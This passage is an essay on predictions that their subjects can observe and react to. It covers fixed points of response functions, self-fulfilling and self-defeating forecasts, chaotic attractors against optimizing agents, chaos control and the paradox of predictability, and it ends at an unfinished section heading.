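# Predictions That the Predicted Agent Can Observe and React To

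## Forecasts that reach the thing they are about

In much of natural science, a forecast does not affect the event it describes. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the usual example, that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence the comet's orbit. Forecasts about people are different, because people can learn of them and change course. The same is true of forecasts about markets, which consist of people, and about machines that take in information and act on it. Such a forecast may turn out true or false only because somebody published it. Philosophers tend to call these forecasts reflexive, economists self-altering, and computer scientists performative.

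Suppose a city has a bridge and a tunnel across its river, and on an ordinary morning 80 percent of the drivers who cross use the bridge. A traffic service predicts this the night before and broadcasts a warning that the bridge will jam. Most of the bridge's regular users hear the warning and take the tunnel, so the jam forms there instead. The forecast would have been right if the service had not broadcast it. Could the service have broadcast a different figure that was still correct after drivers reacted to it? More generally, when can a forecast be true even though its subject has seen it?

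### Public and sealed forecasts

A *public forecast* is one that its subject sees before acting. A *sealed forecast* (economists usually say "private prediction") is one that the forecaster keeps from its subject until after the act. The traffic service would have made a sealed forecast by writing "80 percent" on a card, sealing it in an envelope, and opening the envelope at noon. A sealed forecast may have the same wording as a public one.

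A *self-defeating forecast* turns out false because the forecaster published it. The legal scholar Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, cites the Book of Jonah, in which the prophet announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. The same thing happens when a teacher's warning of likely failure frightens a student into studying and passing. A *self-fulfilling forecast* turns out true because the forecaster published it. If the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely.

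The word "because" in these definitions implies a comparison with what would have happened without the prediction. A bank that is already ruined will fail whether or not an economist predicts it, so the prediction is correct but not self-fulfilling. The philosopher Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) uses an imaginary election to show that the effect of publication can also be a matter of degree. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten tosses favour Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones because he seems to be winning. Jones's chance is now above 99.9 percent. The broadcast did not make the result certain, since all ten tosses could still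 favour Smith, but it would be odd to deny that the prediction helped to fulfil itself. Kopec therefore counts any published prediction that changes the probability of the predicted event as at least weakly reflexive.

Some sociologists use "self-fulfilling prophecy" more narrowly. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what happened and believe the prophecy only reported an existing fact. The British habit of driving on the left doesn't qualify, since everybody knows that each driver keeps left because the others do. The restriction makes sense for a sociologist who studies error, but it leaves out too much for the question of when a public forecast can be true, since a prophecy can fulfil itself even when people understand how it works. Levmore points out that a factory owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies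 perfectly has all the more reason to hold back after a forecast of recession, because the other owners will believe the forecaster.

Publishing a forecast also spoils it as a test of the theory behind it. Kopec gives an example with three voters, A, B and C, and two candidates, X and Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and predicts from it that X will win. If the analyst says nothing, B and C decide by tossing coins. X then wins with probability 3/4 if A votes for X and 1/4 if A does not, so a win for X is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the analyst announces the prediction and this persuades B to vote for X, then X is certain to win if the theory is true and has an even chance if it is false. The ratio drops from three to two. In another version, it drops to 3/4, so a win for X is evidence against the theory even though the analyst predicted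 it.

Levmore's remedy is to test forecasters in a black box. They make predictions over many trials without announcing them, and somebody checks that they have not told different things to different audiences. This works as a test, but many forecasts are meant to change behavior, such as a warning that a student will fail without more study, and they can't do that if they are kept secret.

### The response function and its fixed points

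Write *p* for the forecast that the forecaster publishes and *y* for what then happens. The *response function* R is the rule that leads from one to the other:

y = R(p)

R covers everything that happens between publication and event: who hears the forecast, how much they believe it, what they want to do about it, and how their actions combine. In the city with the bridge, suppose that for every ten percentage points of traffic the service forecasts for the bridge, six percent of the city's drivers move to the tunnel. Then, in percent, R(p) = 80 − 0.6p. If the service publishes 80, the bridge gets 80 − 48 = 32. If it responds by publishing 32 the next morning, the bridge gets about 61, so this time the forecast is too low. If it publishes 50, 30 percent of drivers move away and exactly 50 percent remain.

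A forecast p for which R(p) = p is a *fixed point*. Publishing it makes it true or leaves it true. In this city, 50 is the only figure the service can broadcast without being wrong, but the correct sealed forecast is still 80. So a forecaster who plans to publish has to solve a different problem, and skill at sealed forecasts is not enough to solve it.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses nearly the same notation for a market price and points out how much the forecaster has to know. R depends on credibility. If the drivers trust the service less, so that a ten-point change in the forecast moves traffic by only two and a half points, the fixed point shifts from 50 to 64. A true public forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster is able to find it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that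 a true public forecast exists when R is continuous and its values stay within bounds.

Continuity matters, because a forecaster who has to name one of a few separate options may have no fixed point to publish. Let there be just two options, A and B. Only four response functions are then possible:

| What the subject does | Result if the forecast is A | Result if the forecast is B | Fixed points |
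|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the forecast | B | A | None |
| A in any case | A | A | One: A |
| B in any case | B | B | One: B |
| Whatever the forecast says | A | B | Two: A and B |

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a subject will do A or B. If the subject always does the opposite of what a published forecast says, no published forecast can be true, even if the forecaster knows everything about the subject. A sealed forecast, which the subject doesn't see, can still be right. If the subject will do the same thing regardless of the forecast, the correct forecast is the same whether it is sealed or published. If the subject does whatever the forecast says, either forecast will come true if published, so the forecaster's choice decides what happens.

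Palacio-Vera names the kinds of people who produce such patterns in a crowd. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, which gives rise to the typical traffic problem, while "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, which gives rise to bank runs. The table's first line does not apply directly to a crowd of hermits, though. Each driver in the city wants to be where the others are not, yet the forecast of 50 percent holds because the service may name any share of the traffic and the drivers differ in how readily they switch. Whether a fixed point exists depends partly on what the forecaster is allowed to say.

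### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern brought the problem into economics with a book on business forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928). According to the computer scientist Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. The essay *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) recounts that he also thought economic data too few and too varied for statistical induction, and the processes behind them too complex. Only the first objection depends on publishing the forecast, since the others apply even to forecasts kept secret.

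Twenty years later, Merton took up the opposite case and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term now in ordinary use. He started from a sentence by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false conception come true. His parable is set in 1932 at the Last National Bank, which is sound. One Wednesday an unusual number of factory workers queue at the counters. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and their withdrawals make the bank insolvent. In the notation above, the bank's survival and its failure were both fixed points, and the rumour moved the town from survival to failure. Merton observed that the prophet will afterwards point to the ruined bank as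 proof of having been right all along.

Merton used the parable to make an argument about race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose regular staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the charge. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is better evidence than the parable because it shows what followed when the policy changed, but it doesn't show that a belief was driving the policy. Biggs questions the role of belief in a related example, Merton's claim that whites denied Black children a decent education because they believed them inferior. Biggs suspects that the belief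 was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little.

The self-defeating kind got only a footnote in Merton's essay, under the name "suicidal prophecy". Merton had discussed it in 1936.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as an infant to prevent it, so he grows up among strangers and later kills his father without knowing who he is. Everyone in the story who hears the prophecy tries to defeat it, and their efforts bring it about. What a subject *wants* to do with a forecast is therefore separate from what R returns.

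Merton thought the effect was unique to human affairs. Popper also believed for a time that it separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but he gave up the idea. He explains in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. The conclusion holds even if "expectation" may be too loose a word for anything molecules do, because a computer program that reads a forecast of its own output and then prints something else also has a response function, and we don't need to assume it has beliefs. The effect depends on whether the system reacts to the forecast. Perdomo examines the effect in statistical models that make predictions about individual people. For example, a patient's predicted risk of heart disease influences the treatment, which in turn influences the disease.

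### Paths, destinations and attractors

The forecasts discussed so far have each concerned a single figure or choice, but many forecasts concern a process that unfolds over time. A *path forecast* describes the steps a system takes, while an *outcome forecast* describes where it ends up, regardless of the steps. For example, a taxi passenger may have no idea which streets the driver will take to the airport and still be nearly certain of arriving there.

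Mathematicians call a process of this sort a *dynamical system*, which is anything with a state that changes over time according to a rule. A pendulum's state is its position and speed, and its rule is the law of motion. Left alone, a pendulum with some friction in its bearing swings less and less until it hangs straight down. Hanging at rest is its *attractor*, the state or set of states towards which the system moves from a wide range of starting states. The starting states that lead to an attractor make up its *basin of attraction*.

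On a *chaotic attractor*, a system never comes to rest but keeps moving within a limited set of states, and paths that start close together separate exponentially fast. A small error in measuring the present state therefore soon ruins a path forecast. An error that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold in twenty days. Weather behaves roughly like this. In January, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on 10 July, but they can safely predict that the day will be warmer than 10 January. For a chaotic attractor, an outcome forecast can give the range of states the system will stay within, or how often it will visit each part of that range.

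The taxi also has an unpredictable path and a predictable destination, but the reasons seem quite different. If the police close a street, the driver finds another. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger basin, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, so here it is the driver, the car and the streets together. Flint notes that dynamical systems theory already calls this a system with one or more attractors. The definition is broad enough to cover both a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a crew building a house, although only the crew could read a forecast of its own progress and change its plans.

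## How a chaotic system and an optimizer respond to a forecast

The airport example comes from *Belief in Intelligence* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He would be just as sure of arriving if the friend lived across town and took completely different turns.

Yudkowsky compares this with two more familiar ways of predicting. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from their current positions and working forward step by step. In other cases, a formula gives the answer directly. A coin that starts on heads and is turned over every minute will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same formula gives its face at every minute in between. The prediction about the airport doesn't specify any of the turns, and Yudkowsky can make it without knowing the starting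 point. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

The same is true of chess. A weak player who tries to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only name the move they think is best, and would guess the same move for any lesser grandmaster. But they can still predict that Kasparov will probably win, which is a forecast about a huge class of final positions.

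Chaotic systems seem to put a forecaster in the same position as optimizers do, since their paths are unpredictable but their long-run behaviour is often predictable.

### The path and the long run of a simple map

A map here is a rule that turns each state into the next. The logistic map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), so starting from 0.3 it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. The multiplier 4 makes it chaotic. *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) reviews non-chaotic versions, in which any multiplier between 1 and 3 makes the numbers settle to a single value (0.5 if the multiplier is 2).

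Suppose a forecaster measures the starting value as 0.3 when it is really 0.3001.

| Step | Forecast (from 0.3) | What happens (from 0.3001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |

The forecast is tolerably accurate for eight steps and useless after thirteen. Errors in this map double on average at each step, so an error of 0.0001 grows about 8,000-fold in thirteen steps, to nearly the full range of the map's values.

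Poulin and Touchette (2008) explain where the doubling comes from in *On a generalization of the logistic map*. If we write x as sin²(πθ), each step doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. A digit that was too small to matter at the start therefore eventually reaches the front and determines where x is. Someone who knows only the first thirteen binary digits of θ has none left after thirteen steps.

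Each extra decimal digit of precision extends the horizon by only about 3.3 steps, according to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), so sixteen digits are good for about 53 steps. The paper also shows that a formula doesn't help here as it did with the coin. The logistic map has an exact formula that gives x at any step directly, but the formula multiplies the starting error by the same power of two, so the horizon is practically the same. The paper gets round the problem for paths inside a computer by using exact fractions, but nobody can measure the state of a real system as an exact fraction.

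The long run is much easier to predict. Define y = (2/π) arcsin √x, which also runs from 0 to 1. Over a long path the values of y spread evenly, so y spends half its time between 1/4 and 3/4, which corresponds to x between 0.146 and 0.854. A forecaster can therefore predict, without knowing where x started, that it will spend half its time in that range and about a fifth of its time above 0.9. This fails for some starting values, such as exactly 0.75, where x never moves, but a starting value picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

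As in the drive to the airport, the forecaster can predict something about the end without predicting the beginning or the middle. But the forecast for the map is weaker, because the passenger predicts a particular event at roughly a particular time, while the map's forecaster predicts only frequencies. For example, the best available forecast for whether x will be between 0.146 and 0.854 at step 1,000 is a 50 percent chance.

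*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of chaos in which even the frequencies are unavailable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into one of several patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. The comparison below assumes the easier case of one attractor and steady statistics.

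### Publishing a forecast of a chaotic system

Suppose the forecaster now publishes the forecast. In the simplest case, this does not affect the chaotic system, so the system's response function is constant and a public forecast is exactly as accurate as a sealed one. This is the usual view of the weather. BusinessLIVE's *Rand’s role as a risk barometer* (2018) recounts that Yuval Noah Harari, in his book *Sapiens*, calls a chaotic system "level one" if it does not react to predictions about it, and gives the weather as his example. The label has little to do with chaos, however, since Halley's comet doesn't react to predictions either and its orbit is regular enough to forecast decades ahead.

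Publishing a forecast always has some physical effect. A broadcast, for example, warms the transmitter, and the warm air rises. Suppose publishing a forecast of the map shifts x by a millionth. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so after about twenty steps the path is completely different from the one it would have taken otherwise. The path forecast may then be false because it was published, which would make it self-defeating by the definition in the previous section.

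The shift doesn't reduce how far ahead a forecaster who knows x to six decimal places can predict, because those forecasts are reliable for only about twenty steps anyway. A forecaster who knows x to twelve decimal places could otherwise predict about forty steps ahead, and the shift cuts that to about twenty unless the forecaster can calculate it in advance and include it in the forecast.

More importantly, the shift does not tend to move the path away from the forecast. If the forecast for step 30 was "above 0.9", then after the shift x will be above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, as it would on any other path. There is good evidence that undirected pushes achieve little. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep a simulated chaotic system in one part of its attractor with small pushes, and found randomly chosen pushes ineffective.

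The long-run statistics also stay the same, because the shift only moves x to a slightly different starting point, and almost every starting point gives the same frequencies. Forecasts are less secure in multistable chaos, where a tiny shift near the border between two basins can send the system to a different attractor. This could make the outcome forecast fail, but again only by accident.

### Publishing a forecast of a driver

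Suppose the forecaster publishes a forecast that the friend will take the river road to the airport and arrive by noon. A thief reads it and waits on the river road. The friend hears about the thief, takes the ring road instead, which is five minutes slower, and still arrives before noon. The forecast of the path was self-defeating, but the forecast of the outcome came true.

Naming the ring road wouldn't have made the path forecast correct, because the thief would have gone there. As long as the thief waits on whichever route the forecaster publishes and the friend has another road to use, the friend will never take the published route. But "the car will reach the airport by noon" is true whether the forecaster publishes it or seals it.

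Flint's idea of *robustness* explains why. In *The ground of optimization*, the robustness of an optimizing system depends on how many aspects of it one can disturb, and by how much, before it stops moving towards its target. A ball rolling into a valley is robust to a change of position or speed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint concludes that the ball alone and the ball with a robot differ in degree, since both systems tend towards the same place and the one with the robot can deal with more kinds of trouble. The thief is a barrier of this sort, and the friend can deal with him because the city has other roads and there is time to use them.

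This robustness fails if the disturbance is too large. If the thief has accomplices on every road, or the detour takes two hours, the car won't arrive by noon. Flint would say that the disturbance has pushed the system out of its basin. A forecast can also weaken the effort that made it likely to be true. If the friend reads that they will arrive with plenty of time to spare, he may stop for coffee. He still wants to reach the same destination, but the forecast has undermined one of the conditions for Yudkowsky's confidence.

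The outcome forecast can fail more seriously if the friend no longer wants to reach the airport. Suppose he is also due to fly, and someone he owes money to reads the forecast that he will be there at noon and goes to meet him. The friend finds out and drives to the railway station instead. He is as good at reaching the station as he was at reaching the airport, and the forecast "airport by noon" fails because he can still get where he wants to go.

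Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is highly retargetable, because changing a few cells of its memory will make it move the vase somewhere else. A change that small can't redirect a ball in a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. A few words, such as a published forecast, can retarget a person.

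Even when the friend changes his target in response to a bulletin, the forecaster can sometimes publish a true prediction. Suppose there is no creditor, but fog has closed the airport, and the forecaster knows this and the friend doesn't. If the bulletin mentions the fog, the friend will go to the station, so a prediction of "airport by noon" will be false and "station by noon" will be true. But if there is a creditor who goes wherever the forecaster announces, and the friend avoids him, both predictions will be false because the friend will go to whichever place wasn't announced.

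The friend's target may not have changed, however. Perhaps he wanted to attend a wedding in another city all along, and the flight was a way of getting there. In that case, "He will be at the wedding on Saturday" was a sound outcome forecast before the creditor appeared and still is. Arriving at the airport was only a step toward the wedding for the friend, although it was an outcome for the passenger who needed a lift. When a subject abandons a predicted outcome, it may help to look for a further goal that the outcome served.

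This advice does not help if the subject wants to make the forecast false. Suppose the friend has bet a large sum that he will not be wherever the forecaster publicly predicts. His target changes with each new forecast if we define it as a destination, but it is fixed from the start if we define it as any mismatch between forecast and destination, and he reaches that fixed target robustly. Either way, a forecaster who must publicly name a single destination will be wrong, provided that the friend has somewhere else to go and time to get there.

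### Attractors that count as optimizers

Only the driver can use a forecast, but Flint's definition of an optimizing system does not separate the driver from the chaotic system, since many attractors meet it. One reviewer, in a review published below *The ground of optimization*, argues that the requirement to withstand disturbances is redundant, since a disturbed system that is still in the basin will end up at the attractor anyway. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group's wiki, counts attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and notes that nobody has yet produced a formal definition that the field accepts.

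Only some chaotic systems are optimizing systems by Flint's definition. The map with multiplier 4 fails the test because its path ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and any start outside that interval runs off towards minus infinity, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint rejects a bottle cap for the same reason, since it only keeps the water where it already was. Lorenz's system, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of moving air, passes. Its states converge from a large region of space onto a thin, butterfly-shaped attractor and return to it if disturbed. Although this system meets the definition, it still can't use a forecast.

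The objection therefore succeeds against any version of the contrast that relies on the word "optimizer". Something more specific must distinguish the driver from Lorenz's system. The best candidate is the definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), where an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

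Their main example is a mouse that chooses between going left and going right on an icy floor. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 percent of the time and choosing left 30 percent. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, perhaps from a forecast, it will start going left. The friend changed his route for the same kind of reason. He learned that the river road now led to a thief, and his choice of road depended on where the roads led. In Lorenz's system, by contrast, the rule that moves the state does not depend on what the motion leads to.

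Under this definition, many optimizing systems are not agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater is replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It reached its target well under normal conditions, but it could not have used a warning about the cooler. Its designers would have used such a warning to build it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that produced it, taken together, as an agent. They also question whether retargetability can pick out the agent within a larger system, because changing almost any part of a system changes where that system is likely to end up.

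### One system or two

A second objection is that the contrast depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The driver, the forecaster, the thief and the published forecast are all physical, and together they form one dynamical system with its own rule and possibly its own attractors. On this view, nobody steers away from anything. Flint encourages this view by comparing the search for the part that "does" the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

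Such joint systems have attractors. Suppose that in the previous section's city with the bridge and the tunnel, where R(p) = 80 − 0.6p, the traffic service forecasts each evening that the next day's share of drivers using the bridge will be the same as that day's. The successive shares are 80, 32, 61, 44, 54 and 48, and they converge to 50. Although the drivers react to every forecast, an analyst who doesn't publish a prediction can still predict that the share will settle at 50.

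People with goals who read a forecast and react to it can also form a chaotic system together with the forecaster. Suppose a nightclub's regulars read a forecast of how full it will be. Nobody comes if the forecast is an empty or a packed room, and the club fills up if the forecast is half full. One response function with these properties is R(p) = 4p(1 − p), the map from earlier in this section. A forecast of 75 percent will be right. But if the forecaster publishes last night's attendance every day, starting from 30 percent, attendance will be 84, 54, 99 and then 2 percent, and it will never settle.

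The objection is correct about the joint system, but the parts of that system still differ. When we ask whether a system can steer away from a forecast, we are asking about a part that receives the forecast from outside. If the analyst who predicted that traffic would settle at 50 broadcasts the prediction, drivers may react to that as well, and the analyst becomes part of a larger system about which somebody else could make a sealed forecast. We can always redraw the boundary to include whoever reads the forecast. But a forecaster deciding whether to publish has to draw it somewhere, because the decision concerns who will see the forecast. Given that boundary, the forecaster's announcement affects what drivers do but hardly affects the weather.

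### Defiance without much optimization

A circuit with a light sensor and a lamp can make every forecast it receives false. The forecaster predicts the lamp's state by switching a signal on for "lit" or off for "dark", and the circuit lights the lamp only when the signal is off. This is about the simplest counterpredictive device there is, and it doesn't plan, learn or overcome obstacles. Making forecasts false is therefore not a sign of optimization, since by that measure the circuit would be a better optimizer than a tree.

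The example shows that a system can defy a forecast if it has an input that the content of the forecast can reach and a connection with the right sign from that input to the predicted behaviour. The circuit has both because somebody wired it that way. If someone swaps two wires, the lamp will confirm every forecast, and the circuit will do nothing to correct this. If the forecaster writes the prediction on paper, the prediction won't affect the circuit. The friend with the bet can read the paper, find out about a road closure and change his plan if the first one fails. Optimization adds the ability to keep defying forecasts, or keep reaching the airport, in circumstances that nobody prepared for.

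### Adding a controller to chaos

Physicists have added inputs and connections of this kind to chaotic systems. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat forever. All of them are unstable. A system exactly on one would stay there, but the slightest error grows and carries it off. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) proposed choosing one of these orbits and holding the system on it with tiny, well-timed changes to something the operator can adjust, such as a voltage.

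The control can be worked out by hand for the logistic map. At x = 0.75 the map repeats itself, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but a small deviation doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can change the multiplier by up to one percent, to between 3.96 and 4.04. It does nothing until the path comes within 0.00375 of 0.75, which takes about 180 steps on average. If the path arrives at 0.753, the unaltered map would send it to 0.744, twice as far away on the other side. Using a multiplier of 4.032 for this one step sends it to 0.7499 instead. The next correction can be far smaller, and the path stays at 0.75 for as long as the controller operates.

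In systems with more dimensions, the controller chooses its change so that the next state falls on a line of points that approach the desired orbit by themselves. Ott and colleagues showed that an operator can locate the orbits and work out the corrections from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations. They tested the method on another simple map, with 128 random starting points for each setting. As their theory predicted, the average wait grew as they reduced the largest change the controller could make. Random noise sometimes knocked the system off its orbit, and it then wandered until it came near enough for the controller to catch it again.

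Chaos is an advantage here because an operator can use small adjustments to pick any of a large number of orbits and change to another one later. In a system that already moves in a regular cycle, a small adjustment only alters the cycle slightly. In Flint's terms, the chaotic system and its controller together are highly retargetable. Small adjustments are enough because the chaotic system is sensitive to them, but the controller does the steering. It measures the system's state, calculates where it will go next and chooses a change that brings it closer to the operator's target.

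Miyoshi and Sun used forecasts to control Lorenz's chaotic system, whose attractor has two wings. The state circles in one wing for a while, then switches to the other at irregular intervals. Their program received noisy observations of the state every eight time steps and ran three slightly different forecasts from them. If at least one forecast showed a switch, the program added small pushes to the system, choosing their directions from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Pushes smaller than three percent of the typical observation error could keep the state in one wing for 8,000 time steps.

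Success depended heavily on how far ahead the program forecast. The state takes about 75 steps on average to complete one round. Control rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half rounds, but it usually succeeded with forecasts of four rounds if the pushes were a suitable size. Stronger pushes did not necessarily help.

This makes the switch forecast self-defeating. The forecasting part of the program predicts that the state will change wings, the controlling part responds, and the state stays in its current wing. Without control, the same equations would have carried it into the other wing. Lorenz's equations now have an input through which forecasts can affect the state, and a rule that chooses pushes by where they will lead.

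A controller can also provide robustness. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) reports an experiment with a later Lorenz model that has eight variables. Changing the model's driving force altered its attractor, and with it the long-run behaviour that a forecaster would have relied on. A controller based on a reservoir computer, a type of neural network, then brought the system back close to the original attractor. Forecasting an outcome for a chaotic system therefore relies on the assumption that nobody is controlling it.

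The assumption is still fairly safe for the real atmosphere. Cloud seeding works only in air that is already saturated, and Miyoshi and Sun describe its success as limited. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) found no published study that had applied forecast-based control of this kind to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that a controller of the weather would have to adjust its inputs daily, because new uncertainties keep growing.

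Another way to get predictable results from a chaotic system is to avoid its chaotic parts. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that an atom-sized error in a pinball's position grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces between the discs at the top of the table. No player, however clever, can plan that far ahead. Professional players get predictably high scores by limiting the ball's time among the discs. They catch it on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, which returns it to them along a predictable path.

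### What an attractor cannot do

Some systems with attractors can steer away from a forecast, such as a driver on the way to the airport or Lorenz's system under Miyoshi and Sun's controller. A system cannot do so if publishing the forecast has no effect on it, or only an effect unrelated to what was predicted. This is the case for an uncontrolled chaotic system, and also for the comet and the ball in the valley, which are not chaotic. Such a system may depart from a published path forecast by accident, as the map did after a shift of a millionth, but it has no tendency to do so. Its long-run frequencies also stay the same if it has a single attractor with steady statistics and the disturbance is small and temporary.

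To respond to the thief as he does, the driver must receive the forecast and be able to choose another route based on where it leads. Neither the circuit nor the uncontrolled attractor meets both conditions. A driver who meets them can make the path forecast false and the outcome forecast true on the same morning. Whether he does depends on what he wants after reading the forecasts.

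## Devices and people that do the opposite of what is predicted

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) uses an imaginary box to raise a puzzle about determinism, the view that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The box has a red light and a green light. It receives a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one.

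The box works like the lamp circuit in the previous section, and nothing about it is random. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object in nature, and could calculate the entire future from them. Such an intelligence ought to know which light the box will flash, but if it has to feed its forecast into the box, the forecast will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

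### The argument step by step

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives the clearest statement of the paradox. A predictor has to forecast whether an agent will choose 0 or 1 at a definite later time. The forecast (P) is a physical event, such as writing a digit on a slip of paper, that happens before the agent's act (A).

1. The predictor's task is to make P = A.
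2. The agent learns P before acting. Rummens and Cuypers call this the revelation condition.
3. If the agent learns P, then A = not-P.
4. From steps 2 and 3, A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to make P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation.

Step 3 describes a response function, and in step 4 that function has no fixed point. The argument has no premise about what the predictor knows. Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor unlimited memory, perfect measurements and any computing speed, and it still fails. They also leave open whether the agent is a person or a machine, so the result doesn't depend on free will.

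*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) offers a simple test of whether a person can always satisfy step 3. Somebody announces which way Scriven will turn his head, left or right, and he turns it the other way. A sceptic could reply that the announcer was only guessing, and that a fully informed forecaster would have named the side Scriven turned to, which he might have been unable to avoid. But each guess has an even chance of matching what the informed forecaster would have said. If Scriven defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

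### Why the argument does not refute determinism

Rummens and Cuypers show that the agent's choice can be fixed in advance even though the predictor fails. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then P will be 0 and A will be 1, and anyone who knows the set-up can work this out beforehand. Even the predictor can work out that the agent will choose 1, but it can't make a correct forecast by writing 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

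Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictor. An *external* predictor is outside the universe and its forecasts have no effect on anything inside. An *embedded* predictor is part of the universe, so its forecasts are events there like any others. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start. In a deterministic universe the laws fix both the embedded predictor's forecast and the agent's act:

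P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

An external predictor makes its own forecast, P\*, which is correct if P\* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. For example, if the embedded predictor writes 0, the external one correctly predicts 1. The embedded predictor is correct only if P = A, which is a third equation in only two unknowns. The laws already fix P and A, and they need not be equal.

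An agent can't defy an external predictor. Its action A would have to be the opposite of the prediction P\*, but P\* equals A by definition, so the agent would have to do the opposite of what it does.

No real forecaster is external in this sense, but some come close enough. An astronomer calculating Jupiter's position can ignore the computer's gravitational pull on the planet. Sealing a forecast about a person is similar, because it removes the main way the forecast could affect what the person does.

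Rummens and Cuypers are too pessimistic about forecasts that reach their subject. They write the predictor's task as P = f(P), where f(P) is what the agent does after hearing forecast P, and say that such equations generally have no solution. They treat an agent who goes along with every forecast as an exception. But with two options, only one of the four possible response functions has no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays true once the agent hears it. With n options, the share without a fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25 percent for two options, 35 percent for ten, and below 37 percent for any number. Real agents need not be spread evenly over the possible functions, but the count gives no reason to think that a true public forecast is usually impossible.

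We can also conclude less about free will from the paradox than several earlier writers hoped. Rummens and Cuypers point out that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, since a simple machine can do the opposite of what is predicted. Unpredictability is not necessary either, because if somebody predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you can help freely and make the prediction true.

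### An agent who works out the forecast alone

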